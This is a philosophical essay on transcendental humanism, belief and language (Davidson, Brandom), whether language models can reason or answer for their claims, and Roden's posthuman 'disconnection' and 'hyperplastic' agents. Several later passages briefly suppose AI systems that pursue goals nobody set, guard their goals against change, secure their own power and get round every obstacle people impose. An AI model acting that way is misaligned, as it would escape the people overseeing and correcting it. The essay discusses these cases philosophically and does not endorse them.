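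The philosopher Alva Noë replies that our concepts may be as fine as our perception, because we can pick out a shade we have no name for with a phrase like "all blues lighter than the blue I currently see". Roden answers that this works only for qualities that fall into a neat order, and the character of many sounds doesn't. He suspects that most listeners could distinguish eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a piece by the composer Iannis Xenakis, from its first second repeated eight times. They would know that the loop lacked something without being able to describe its structure.

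A phenomenologist could concede all of this and leave the unrecognisable shades to psychologists. Time is harder to concede, because in Husserl's theory it unifies the rest of experience. To hear a melody, we have to hear each note as following the ones before it. Husserl therefore said that every moment of experience includes an impression of the present, a "retention" of what has just passed and a "protention", or anticipation, of what comes next. He also said that the flow of experience is continuous and has this threefold structure in every part.

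Roden asks how anyone could know this from experience. If felt time has gaps, we don't notice them, so part of its structure is dark. If it has no gaps, every stretch of it divides endlessly into shorter stretches with the same structure, which nobody could check however closely they paid attention. Either way, Husserl's theory depends on a structure beyond the evidence he allows himself.

One could reply that we grasp the continuity of time through a rule, just as we grasp the infinity of the numbers without counting them. Roden considers this reply and asks how we know that the rule applies at every scale. His question is a good one because felt time is a fact about creatures like us, and it could turn out not to follow the rule.

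The best reply is to argue for the structure as Kant would, instead of claiming that we can see it. If nobody could hear a melody without somehow retaining the earlier notes, then retention must occur, even if we have no idea how. This argument keeps part of Husserl's theory but gives up his method. It also weakens the connection with human beings. Roden mentions the widely held assumption that brains track time with networks that feed earlier inputs back into later ones, and a machine could do that too.

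Thompson replies differently. He agrees that phenomenologists need experiments, but says they offer more than data about what we notice, because they also supply concepts that scientists can use. Roden (2014), in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena by David Roden*, accepts that phenomenology can be fruitful in this way, and denies only that reflection by itself can guarantee what experience must always be like. The philosopher Michael Wheeler offers a compromise in which phenomenologists say what it is to be an agent, cognitive scientists find the mechanisms, and each group can revise its views in light of the other's work. Roden answers that if science can overturn a claim about what agency must be, the claim has no special authority. He seems to be right, but phenomenology can still be a rich source of good hypotheses.

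### Stroud's objection

In an influential 1968 article, Barry Stroud raised a problem for Kant's way of arguing for hidden conditions. Suppose someone argues that thought or language is possible only if a certain claim about the world is true. Stroud said a sceptic can always reply that it is enough for us to *believe* the claim, or for it to look true to us.

Kant's "Refutation of Idealism" shows how this works. I know that one of my feelings came before another. To be aware of that order, Kant argued, I must be aware of something that lasted from the earlier feeling to the later one. I can't find anything lasting within myself, because my feelings come and go, so there must be lasting things outside me. Stroud's sceptic can accept almost all of this but say that I only need to believe I am surrounded by lasting things.

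An argument from how we must think to how the world must be needs what Stroud called a "bridge of necessity". Idealism could provide one, because it leaves no gap between the world and how we think of it. But if idealism is already true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument from how we must think is unnecessary. Transcendental humanism still needs idealism, because it is the part of Kant's philosophy that makes the mind the source of the world's order. Kant had other arguments for his idealism, and the humanist needs at least one of them to succeed.

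Some critics of Stroud's objection ask why it should be easier to prove that one thought requires another than to prove that a thought requires something in the world, which he never really explained. Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, points out that Stroud's objection must work against every possible argument of this kind, including those nobody has thought of. Schüz argues that Stroud can justify such a sweeping claim only with a transcendental argument of his own, about what makes a belief objective. This commits him to some truths that are part of our standard of objectivity, much as the metre bar in Paris was part of the standard of length. Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, also rejects Stroud's case but thinks we should give up the ambitious arguments anyway, because they give us no better reason to believe in the outside world than our senses do.

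Answering Stroud might not help a humanist much, however, because neither Kant's refutation nor P. F. Strawson's later version of it shows that the human mind is the source of anything. Kant's refutation, if it works, proves that there are lasting things distinct from me. Strawson concludes in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that objects exist independently of any subject.

### Modest transcendental arguments

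Many philosophers have responded to Stroud by claiming less. A modest transcendental argument, as Stern defines it, shows only how things must appear to us or what we must believe. Stroud thought such arguments could be valuable. If nobody can think without a certain belief, nobody can consistently reject it. Rejecting it would be like saying "I believe that it is raining and it is not raining", which could be true but no one can sensibly assert. He called such beliefs invulnerable but insisted that they might still be false.

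Koo uses transcendental arguments to develop an account of human nature, and rejects the assumption that such arguments require a subject who is the origin of everything else. Koo's model is Davidson's argument, which starts from the fact that people communicate. The conclusion of such an argument is necessary only for those who accept its starting point, so Davidson's argument cannot persuade someone who insists that we are under the illusion of speaking a language.

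Koo's own argument is that to be human in the full sense is to be a person. Others must be able to interpret a person as mostly rational, and a person must be able to evaluate their own desires, including judging some more worthwhile than others. Koo argues that these capacities depend on living in language, but only sketches the case, and someone could reasonably doubt that evaluating a desire always takes words. Even if it does, the conclusion is about persons rather than a species. Koo allows that creatures from distant planets could be persons, and notes that we hesitate to treat infants as persons in the full sense.

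Kant's argument about value can also take a modest form. Perhaps any being that acts for reasons must regard itself as an end and, to be consistent, must regard other rational beings as ends too. Stern's *Silencing the Sceptic?* examines how far Stroud's objection affects such arguments in ethics. The objection would be that having to see ourselves as ends does not make us ends. This may be less damaging in ethics than in a theory of the external world, because a principle that every rational agent must follow would already give us much of what we want from morality. It would protect humans and rational AIs from each other.

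If only the modest arguments survive, human beings keep very little of the privilege that transcendental humanism gave them. We may be unable to think without the idea of cause and effect, but needing the idea gives us no role in making causes work. An AI that needed the same idea would be in our position, and one that managed without it would show that the idea is indispensable only to some thinkers. Humans would still have to start their inquiries from concepts they can't do without, but this is anthropocentric only in the descriptive sense, like a cardiologist's interest in human hearts, and gives humans no higher rank. Someone who opposes replacing humanity because the world would lose its source of order and meaning therefore needs something as strong as Kant's idealism. They would also have to show that no machine could take over human minds' supposed role.

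## The claim that only humans can mean and reason

A humanist who finds Kant's idealism hard to believe can try to do without it, as the American philosopher Robert Brandom does. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), he treats the idea that our minds supply the structure of what we know as an optional later development in Kant. He keeps the idea that having a mind means being responsible for what one thinks and does. On this view, the world has its order whether or not anybody describes it, but claims, beliefs and reasons exist only among creatures who share a language and hold one another to its rules.

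In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden classes this as a milder, realist version of transcendental humanism. It is still a strong claim, because if humans are the only creatures who hold one another to such rules, then anything else that seems to think or mean something does so only because we interpret it that way.

### Davidson on belief and language

Donald Davidson's essay "Thought and Talk" has one of the clearest arguments that thought needs language. In Roden's summary it goes roughly like this:

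1. To believe something is to hold it true, for example that there is a cat behind the wall.
2. Holding something true requires a grasp of truth, and of the possibility of being mistaken.
3. Anyone who grasps that has the concept of belief, since a belief is what can be mistaken.
4. Nobody has that concept without using it, which means crediting others with true or false beliefs about the same things.
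5. Crediting others with definite beliefs takes a common language to express them in.
6. So only creatures with a language have beliefs.

Davidson's example for the fifth step is a dog that hears its master come in. We say the dog knows that its master is home. The master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of the bank. Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is. We could ask a person. A neighbour may believe that Mr Smith is home without knowing that the president of the bank is, and what she says will show this.

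The example is a good one, but it supports less than Davidson needs. Perhaps the dog has a belief about a smell and a familiar footstep that no English sentence fits, and the difficulty is in translating it. The second step of the argument is also doubtful. A dog that runs to the door, finds the postman and goes back to its basket seems to have made a mistake and corrected it. Davidson could reply that the dog merely changed its behaviour, and that calling this a correction assumes it had a belief to correct. That's fair, but it shows only that the behaviour doesn't prove a belief. It gives no reason to think that being wrong requires the *idea* of being wrong. A toddler who looks for her ball under the sofa seems to believe it is there, even if she does not yet understand what a belief is.

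Anyone can ask a chatbot whether Mr Smith runs the bank, and what follows if he does, and get an answer as precisely worded as they like. So, unlike with the dog, it is easy to find a description that fits the belief, but we can doubt whether the chatbot has a belief at all.

### Brandom on sentience, sapience and keeping score

Brandom agrees with Davidson that belief needs language, but he starts from public assertions to avoid picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head. He calls a creature sentient if it responds reliably to differences in its surroundings, and sapient if it can also give reasons and assess them. A parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as any person. But it does not take "that's red" to imply "that's coloured" or to rule out "that's green", so for Brandom it has not claimed anything.

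A second distinction concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them. By this standard, a frog catching flies and a robot running a maze both qualify. Brandom thinks their beliefs get their content from whoever interprets them, and calls this derived intentionality. But interpreting something involves having thoughts about it. If every thought got its content from a further interpreter, the chain would never end, so some creatures must have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Brandom proposes that it belongs to communities whose members treat one another as bound by what they say.

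In such a community, an assertion is a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles the speaker to it. Listeners keep score by tracking each speaker's commitments and whether the speaker is entitled to them.

Roden illustrates this with Spiderman. If you see a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper, you are entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing the building. You are not yet entitled to say that Peter Parker is, because you don't know that he is Spiderman. A friend who does know will take your remark to be about Peter Parker but won't expect you to say so. To understand you, the friend has to keep track of both what your remark implies given what the friend knows and what it implies given what you know.

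Brandom reads Kant as holding that judging differs from anything a non-sapient creature does because the judge is responsible for the judgment. This requires no soul or special mental substance, so Brandom's theory appeals to people who want human thought to be both exceptional and natural. The difficulty is explaining how any creature came to be responsible for anything.

### Roden's objection about the interpreter

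Brandom holds that creatures make rules by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect, rather than finding them in nature. He also accepts that speakers descend, by natural processes, from animals that could not speak. So he needs to explain how an animal without language could treat a performance as correct or incorrect.

On the simplest account, a rule is a regularity in what people do. Brandom rejects this, using an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Your answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So your answers don't show which rule you were following. Your dispositions, meaning what you *would* have said about larger numbers, don't settle it either, because people make mistakes. Brandom argues that a person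 can break a rule but cannot act against their own dispositions, so the rule and the dispositions must be different.

His own account adds sanctions. A ticket-taker makes a ticket an entitlement to enter by letting in people who have one and keeping everyone else out. In principle he could do this with trained reactions alone, before anyone has a language.

Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi replied that the old problem returns, and Roden builds on their reply. Opening the door to a ticket-holder fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter. It also fits a rule that nobody may enter, which the ticket-taker has misapplied, and a rule that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles. Nothing in his reactions determines which rule he is following. If he thinks "this person has a right to come in", that thought does determine it, but then he already has a thought with a content,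 and the sanctions were supposed to explain how such thoughts are possible.

One could say that the behaviour follows a rule if a suitable interpreter would read it that way. We easily read the ticket-taker's behaviour that way because we know about tickets. But the theory then depends on an interpreter without saying what a creature must be like to be one. Brandom had made the same complaint about Dennett. Joseph Heath tried to explain rules by starting with two creatures who each expect the other to respond to certain acts with sanctions. Roden objects that expecting something already means having a thought about it.

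Roden thinks that explaining meaning through interpretation tells us too little, not that it is false. We know that we interpret each other, but we don't know what else could do it, or how differently. This seems right as a criticism of the boundary Brandom wants to draw, though it does not show that a frog or a robot has original intentionality. Kripke's puzzle also troubles nearly every theory of meaning, so it would be unfair to hold it against Brandom's in particular. But someone who says that only speakers can mean anything has to explain what qualifies a speaker as a scorekeeper, and Brandom's theory does not explain this.

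### Brandom's best reply

A blog essay, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), defends Brandom against Roden by lowering the standard for how precisely a rule must be fixed. A regularity fits many rules. Dispositions rule out some of them, and a practice in which creatures correct one another rules out more. These never leave exactly one rule, but they may narrow the range enough that talk of commitments is no longer arbitrary. Dennett similarly thought that patterns in general could be more or less definite.

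The essay also draws on Brandom's later book on Hegel, *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), to argue that the remaining looseness in rules is useful. A judge, for example, must apply the law as earlier judges applied it, but their rulings fit several readings. She chooses one that makes sense of most of them, perhaps calling one or two mistaken, and presents it as what the law had meant all along. Later judges will do the same with her ruling. On this account, rules become more definite as people go back over past cases, which could not happen if the rules had been fully definite from the start.

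This is a strong reply, because real rules can be indefinite. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a parking ban covers motorcycles without anyone concluding that there was no ban. The reply is less convincing as an account of how interpretation began, because the judge can already read. There would have to be earlier, simpler stages in which animals corrected one another without any clear idea why. But if rules can be more or less definite, such stages are at least possible, which Roden's objection seemed to rule out.

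This reply weakens the humanist's position. If rules come in degrees, then being a creature that follows them presumably does too, and there is no sharp line between sapience and sentience. Apes that punished cheats would have some degree of sapience, and machines that corrected each other might too.

### Negarestani's inhumanism

The philosopher Reza Negarestani adopts most of Brandom's account and uses it against the idea of a fixed human nature. In *The Labor of the Inhuman* (2014), an essay for the journal e-flux, he treats being human as a commitment. Anyone who makes a commitment has to work out what else it commits them to, and may have to revise it when they find out. Negarestani thinks the same is true of the commitment to being human, and that revising it may lead to something that looks nothing like our present picture of ourselves. He therefore calls the view inhumanism, although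 he presents it as humanism followed through to its consequences.

For Negarestani, to be human is to be able to take part in giving and asking for reasons. He says the boundary between sapience and sentience is one of function, not structure, so it depends on what a thing can do, whatever it is made of. He also says that the boundaries of the "we" who reason together are open to negotiation and construction. It follows that a machine could be human in his sense if it could take part in this practice. He excludes animals, because he will not extend responsibilities and entitlements to creatures that merely sense and react. Without the capacity to reason, he writes, being human is only a biological fact. His view therefore faces the usual difficulty about infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

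Roden calls Negarestani's position a "bounded inhumanism". Negarestani has dropped the idea of a special human essence, but he still requires any serious intelligence to be a subject of discourse, able to judge what it does by public standards. Roden finds the same requirement in the transcendental humanism of Brandom and of Wilfrid Sellars, on whose work Brandom draws. He thinks nobody is in a position to know that intelligence requires this, because we have met only one kind of reasoner and are mistaking its habits for the conditions of intelligence in general.

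"Transcendental" seems a fairer label here than "humanism". Negarestani distinguishes reasoners from everything else, and humans qualify only because they reason. If machines can reason, his theory gives no grounds for excluding them.

### Whether language models grasp inferences

In Brandom's theory, a speaker must handle inferences properly and answer for what they say. The two usually go together in people, but a machine can do the first without the second. A calculator can get the sums on a tax return right, for example, but the accountant who signs the return is responsible for them.

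Language models do much better than calculators on the first requirement. A chatbot told that Spiderman is Peter Parker will conclude that Peter Parker is climbing the building, and it can explain why a bystander who hasn't heard would not say so. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that such models learn meanings in the process. We understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without anything to point at, because these terms get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and human writing is full of evidence about those relations.

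Several inferentialists, who explain meaning by the inferences that connect claims, go further. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues for understanding the models through Brandom's semantics, while acknowledging tensions between the two. According to *Artificial Persons*, Simonelli (2026) defends an inferentialist account on which an AI system could have sapience without sentience. The boldest position, which is not inferentialist, is Cappelen and Dever's (2025). In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from plain observations of what ChatGPT does and argue from the connections between mental capacities that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

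On the other side, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that relations among concepts are enough for meaning, though it allows that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. Millière and Buckner question whether correlations between words amount to inferential roles or only imitate them without the force of a rule. They also mention a middle view, on which a chatbot's words keep the meaning they have in the human community even though it has no original intentionality. In Brandom's terms, the chatbot's meaning would be derived, like the frog's.

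Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that models conform to the patterns of good inference without following its rules. A child learns to speak among people who treat her remarks as right or wrong and expect her to stand by them. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model to produce likely sequences of words, and feedback from human raters adjusts it further.

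That conclusion needs more support than it gets. Kripke argued that *nobody's* past behaviour fixes which rule they follow, so this cannot be a special defect of machines. On Brandom's account, correction by others settles which rule a person follows, and raters also correct the model when they mark its answers as good or bad. Sambrotta could reply that raters don't treat the model as having made a commitment. That may be right, but it is a fact about the raters. The argument also risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from the fact that developers trained a model to predict words that it does nothing else.

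Experiments can help a little here. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert even when true, because asserting something means presenting oneself as believing it. The puzzle suits Davidson's argument because seeing what is wrong with the sentence takes some grasp of what belief is.

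The models mostly did detect it. When told that a speaker, Robin, had sincerely made such a statement, they rated it worse than an ordinary sentence and better than a flat contradiction, as people do. When Robin was instead described as reading the first half from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, the share of the models' answers accepting the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

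The models did worse on the next test. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker in a given situation could say, and separately what situation a speaker must be in if she says a given thing, two questions whose answers ought to match. For example, suppose a speaker's evidence shows that a claim is true, but she believes it is false. When asked what she could say, the models had her simply deny the claim, but when asked who might utter Moore's odd sentence, they picked her. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. It often consisted of recalling the puzzle and applying a rule about it, and some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

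A philosophy student would mention Moore too, so mentioning him proves little. The mismatch is better evidence, because someone who had worked out what Robin must believe should not give two incompatible accounts of her. Still, the twelve models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight systems of various sizes, so stronger models may do better. If a stronger model gave matching answers throughout, it would be hard to deny that it had a working concept of belief, at least as it applies to other people.

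### Whether a model can answer for what it says

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the second requirement has nothing to do with performance, so no score on such a test could show that a machine meets it. When a person talks to a chatbot, only the person keeps score of commitments and entitlements. People decide whether the output is correct and take the blame if it isn't, and the output counts for nothing until somebody takes it up. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and in which you bear the consequences. In his view, no behaviour can show that a machine has such a position, however capable it becomes.

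This explains why a lawyer who files a brief full of precedents invented by a chatbot answers to the court for them, and would still do so if the chatbot were twice as capable. Theories of machine understanding tend to leave this responsibility out. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau similarly shifts the discussion from reference to commitment and accountability, because a model may succeed in referring to things and still produce falsehoods about them.

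Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took Claude Sonnet's short answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends and treated it as a set of commitments. He then pushed the model to restate its position in morally loaded terms and told it to suppose an empirical finding that clashed with one of its hopeful premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for what it withdrew. This was one answer from one model, and politicians sometimes do the same. Muhammad concludes only that such explanations are tools in our exchange of reasons and that the models are not yet clear participants. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale describes the models as "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it".

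There is also no settled term for the outputs. Sambrotta considers whether a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, but objects that in an ordinary chat nobody can say who that someone is. He also rejects the comparison with a small child's half-assertions, and settles on "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertion but nobody to take responsibility for them. The comparison with children deserves more consideration than he gives it. Parents hold a two-year-old to "I'll share" as a courtesy, well before she understands what a promise is, and she comes to understand it partly because they hold her to it.

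Fenoglio's argument has a similar gap. If standing comes from a position that scorekeepers confer, then humans have it because other humans confer it on them, and he needs to explain what entitles those other humans to keep score. This is the same problem as Roden's unexplained interpreter. Fenoglio considers the conventions that groups of interacting models develop, and says these are only stable patterns until people take them up. But a thousand software agents might check one another's work, refuse contributions from those that keep making errors, and readmit them after a run of good ones. They would be doing at least as much as the ticket-taker did, so anyone who thinks his reactions created an entitlement needs a reason to deny that theirs do.

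Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in the required position, but we can imagine how this might begin. Users already stop trusting a chatbot that has misled them, which is the basic kind of sanction Brandom describes. A system could keep a record of its claims, withdraw the ones that proved wrong and notify everyone who had relied on them. Legislatures could give it a legal status, as they have done for corporations.

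There is a good reason to withhold this standing from machines, since a company in trouble could shift the blame to its chatbot. But that doesn't show that machines could never have it. If Fenoglio is right that people confer this standing, then humans will remain the only ones who can answer for claims for as long as people choose not to confer it on machines.

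## Whether every future agent must resemble humans

If Davidson and Brandom are right that having beliefs and acting for reasons require a shared language, then any future AI system that acted for itself would have to make claims and answer to others for them, much as people do. This would be true even of a system in the distant future that had no body and thought a thousand times faster than we do. Transcendental humanism therefore predicts that every agent that technology ever produces will share the basic form of human agency.

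Roden calls this prediction *anthropologically bounded posthumanism*, because it sets human bounds on what posthumans could be like. On the rival view, *anthropologically unbounded posthumanism*, posthumans might turn out to be as talkative and sociable as we are, but we could find out what they are like only by making them or becoming them.

### The argument for the bounded view

Roden reconstructs the case for the bounded view like this:

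1. Certain constraints on thinking and acting hold for every agent.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints hold for every agent.
3. Human agents know that they are agents.
4. So human agents can correctly infer that the constraints hold for every agent.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So human agents can correctly infer that the constraints would hold for posthumans.

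Few people would deny that humans know they are agents, and posthumans are agents by definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on its first two premises.

Premise 1 is easy to accept if the constraints are weak. For example, every agent must be able to affect something, but we can infer almost nothing about a successor from that. The humanist needs a stronger constraint, such as having a language, and it is much harder to show that every possible agent would meet it.

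Premise 2 holds only if reflecting on our own actions can reveal what acting must be for anyone. Not every shared feature can be discovered by reflection. Every mammal has a four-chambered heart, but you can know that you are a mammal without knowing this, and people had to dissect animals to find out. A transcendental argument is supposed to show what agency requires through reflection alone, but Stroud's objection applies here too, since perhaps we only have to *think* of agents as speakers who answer for their claims.

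The argument could fail because no rich constraint holds for every agent, in which case agents quite unlike us are possible. It could also fail because such a constraint holds but we cannot know it. Every future agent will then resemble us, although nobody is entitled to say so beforehand. Roden's points about "dark" experience and Brandom's unexplained interpreter show at most that we don't know the limits of possible minds. To show that agents quite unlike us are possible, he also needs a believable example of one.

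Wennemann's posthuman persons, who respond to reasons and belong to a moral community, illustrate what the bounded view allows. An eight-legged robot that slept all winter could be such a person, but a machine that ran factories for centuries would not qualify if it had nobody to justify itself to and no idea of why it should. Roden concludes that Wennemann's posthumans would have to be social and arguably linguistic beings.

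Some posthumans would plausibly resemble humans. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, discusses attempts to scan a human brain and reproduce its workings on a computer. The result might think much faster than any human, but it would still think in a human way because it would be a copy of a human brain. That gives us no reason to expect human-like thinking from a system that engineers built on some other plan.

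### The disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) bases his definition of posthumans on the worldwide network of people and the things they make and keep, which he calls the Wide Human. He avoids defining posthumans as beings that lack an essential human feature, because he thinks that if humans have an essence, nobody knows what it is. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and farm animals belong, and so do people, who depend on the network about as much as it depends on them. For instance, we can add very large numbers only because somebody taught us a written number system and a routine for using it.

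A *wide descendant* is anything that some part of the Wide Human, or an earlier wide descendant, brings about by a technical process. People with edited genes, uploaded minds and AI systems could all qualify. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if:

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of something that has.

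A castaway who lives on fish and coconuts has not become posthuman, because no technical alteration took her out of the network. Roden also requires posthumans to be agents, in order to exclude things like a discarded phone, which does nothing for itself once it is no longer useful.

He compares disconnection to the way a population becomes a new species when it stops interbreeding with others, whatever the cause. Disconnection could happen gradually, and some beings might stay partly connected. The thesis does not imply that posthumans would be more intelligent or better than humans.

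In 2013 Roden judged that AI systems were not disconnected, because people had to build, maintain and power them. This is still true of today's AI agents, which can work for long periods without supervision but run on chips and electricity that people supply.

In a later paper, Roden emphasises purposes and says that posthumans could acquire ones that humans did not set. Having such purposes is different from being able to function alone. An AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it while depending on a rented data centre, and a self-repairing space probe might outlast humanity while doing exactly what its designers wanted. The probe fits the 2013 definition better, but someone worried about being replaced has more reason to fear the AI system.

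### Functional autonomy

If posthumans must be agents, Roden needs an idea of agency that doesn't assume a human-like mind. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself. Its *functional autonomy* is its capacity to use the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. Functional autonomy does not require a language, shared norms or the ability to reflect on one's desires.

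By this measure a bacterium has a little functional autonomy and a large company may have a lot. A Kantian could object that Roden has changed the subject from agency to survival. They are partly arguing about the word "agent", but the bounded view was supposed to identify what we might one day have to deal with, and something able to take over the power stations could do so whether or not we call it an agent.

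A more serious worry is that self-maintenance may be the wrong minimum requirement for agency. Suppose an AI system carried out a complicated plan for ten years and then shut itself down, as it had always intended. It would look like an agent even if it had done nothing to preserve itself beyond what the plan required.

Roden suggests what posthumans might be like, but does not forecast any of it. Technology might let people share a rich form of thinking without words. They might then stop using language and lose the kind of belief that a sentence can express. A swarm of separate processing units might have experiences that do not belong to any self. Roden takes this idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who links our sense of self to having our senses and limbs in a single body.

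Nobody knows whether such beings are feasible. Roden expects disconnection to be *diachronically emergent*, which means that nobody could work out its important features from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Once it had happened, people could predict similar cases. This may be too pessimistic, since engineers often foresee some of what a new machine will do, but it is a fair warning about technologies that do not exist yet.

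### The hyperplastic agent

Roden's most extreme example is a *hyperplastic* agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its own structure without losing its agency or the ability to keep making such changes. A person with unpleasant memories connected to the taste of milk may need hours of therapy to get rid of them. A hyperplastic agent would find the circuits that link the taste to the memories and disconnect them.

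Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, argues that such an agent would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. He relies on Davidson's view that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. A physical law presumably covers what happened, described in terms of light, nerves and brain cells. But no strict law connects seeing blood in a kitchen with believing that someone has been murdered. Whether we should credit Helen with this belief depends on what else she thinks and wants, and we might change our minds on learning more about her. We can describe her physically without having to make sense of her in this way.

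From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A hyperplastic agent does not change itself at random. It has what Roden calls an Agenda, which includes staying alive, staying hyperplastic and whatever else it is aiming for.
2. It carries out the Agenda by making physical changes to itself.
3. If the Agenda were about beliefs and desires, the agent would have to infer from each physical change what it would believe and want afterwards.
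4. Without laws connecting the physical and the mental, it cannot infer this reliably. Past experience is little help, because rules of thumb work only for creatures whose basic design stays much the same.
5. It cannot rely on ordinary psychology either. You can expect to keep a belief until you meet evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent might delete the belief by accident while adjusting something else.
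6. So it must plan in other terms. Other hyperplastic agents could not predict it by its beliefs and desires, and neither could we.

Davidson thought we understand strangers by assuming that they are mostly rational and that most of their beliefs are true. If Roden is right, this method would not work on a hyperplastic agent.

### Whether belief and desire would be useless to it

The argument depends on Davidson being right, which Roden assumes without trying to prove. He mentions that one could try to reduce psychology to physical science without laws linking the two. One could also argue that no scientific theory is a set of generalisations, which would make psychology less of an exception. If such a reduction succeeds, a hyperplastic agent might be able to calculate what it would believe after a change.

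Even if Davidson is right that there are no strict laws connecting the mental and the physical, it doesn't follow that we can have no reliable expectations. An anaesthetist has no strict law connecting drugs with consciousness, but she knows that her patient will stop feeling pain. Roden would answer that her patients all have similar brains, whereas a hyperplastic agent may have redesigned itself since the last time a rule worked. That is a good answer if the agent changes itself constantly, but an agent that can change everything need not do so. It could leave most of its structure alone, alter a copy of itself and talk to the copy to learn what the change did. The lack of laws would not prevent this, because Davidson's interpreter works from what people say and do and needs no knowledge of their brains. AI developers already do something like this when they retrain a model and question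 it to find out what has changed.

A hyperplastic agent might also have a reason to leave parts of itself unchanged. Roden got the idea from an essay by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-modifying systems would usually protect their goals from change, because a system with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones. Talk of beliefs and desires would then be useful to the extent that the agent kept itself stable, and useless only if it rebuilt itself so often and so thoroughly that nothing lasted long enough to interpret.

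Roden admits that this may be impossible in a world like ours. He describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit, meant to weaken our confidence in familiar ideas of agency, not to prove them wrong. It does this reasonably well, since an agent could be very hard to understand without reaching that limit.

In 2013, however, Roden had denied that any posthuman would be uninterpretable in principle. That would require a fixed limit on human understanding, which sounds like the human essence he rejects. He also suggested that the technology that produced posthumans might produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways. His denial is consistent with his claim that hyperplastic agents resist interpretation if they resist only interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires. He says elsewhere that they might be open to some other kind.

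### An agent nobody could recognise

Roden also considers the objection that hyperplastic agents might be so hard to understand that we could not recognise them as agents at all. He presents the problem as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says that there could be agents we are unable to recognise. Charybdis replies that this is absurd, because a concept cannot cover things nobody could apply it to.

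Roden argues that siding with Charybdis would not save the bounded view, because agents would then be whatever our present practices lead us to call agents, which tells us little about a future without us. But siding with Scylla creates a problem for the disconnection thesis, because if we cannot tell which things are agents, we cannot tell when a disconnection has happened. Roden accepts this consequence. He even gives up self-maintenance as a condition of agency, arguing that a hyperplastic agent has no fixed structure to maintain.

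He probably concedes too much. Recognising an agent is easier than interpreting one. We can see that ants are defending a nest without knowing what they think, or whether they think at all. People could likewise notice that a machine repaired itself, secured its power supply and got round every obstacle they put in its way, without knowing what it believed. So functional autonomy gives Roden a usable test, even if it misses some agents. Without any test, the claim that there could be posthumans is hard to support or refute.

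*Note on Anthropocentrism* suggests another answer to Charybdis. Our idea of agency starts from the way we treat one another, but nothing fixes in advance how far we might revise it. Posthumans might have an idea of agency that applied to both them and us, and that explained why we had failed to understand them. The essay questions whether they would even count as posthuman if no such account were possible. This seems sensible, since something can exist before anyone is able to recognise it, as viruses did when they made people ill in 1600.

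Wennemann complains that Roden's account seems to break the bounds of sense, and asks whether we could recognise a posthuman *person* who fell outside all our categories of personhood. Perhaps we couldn't, but Roden's account requires only that something could act without being a person.

### Wolfendale's reply

Several philosophers agree with Roden that intelligence does not require a human body, but think it does require reason. Negarestani is one of them, though he started closer to the opposite view. Le recounts in *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019) that Negarestani's first book drew on Nick Land, whose philosophy confronts readers with an extinction that human concepts of reason cannot grasp. He later turned to Sellars, Brandom and Hegel.

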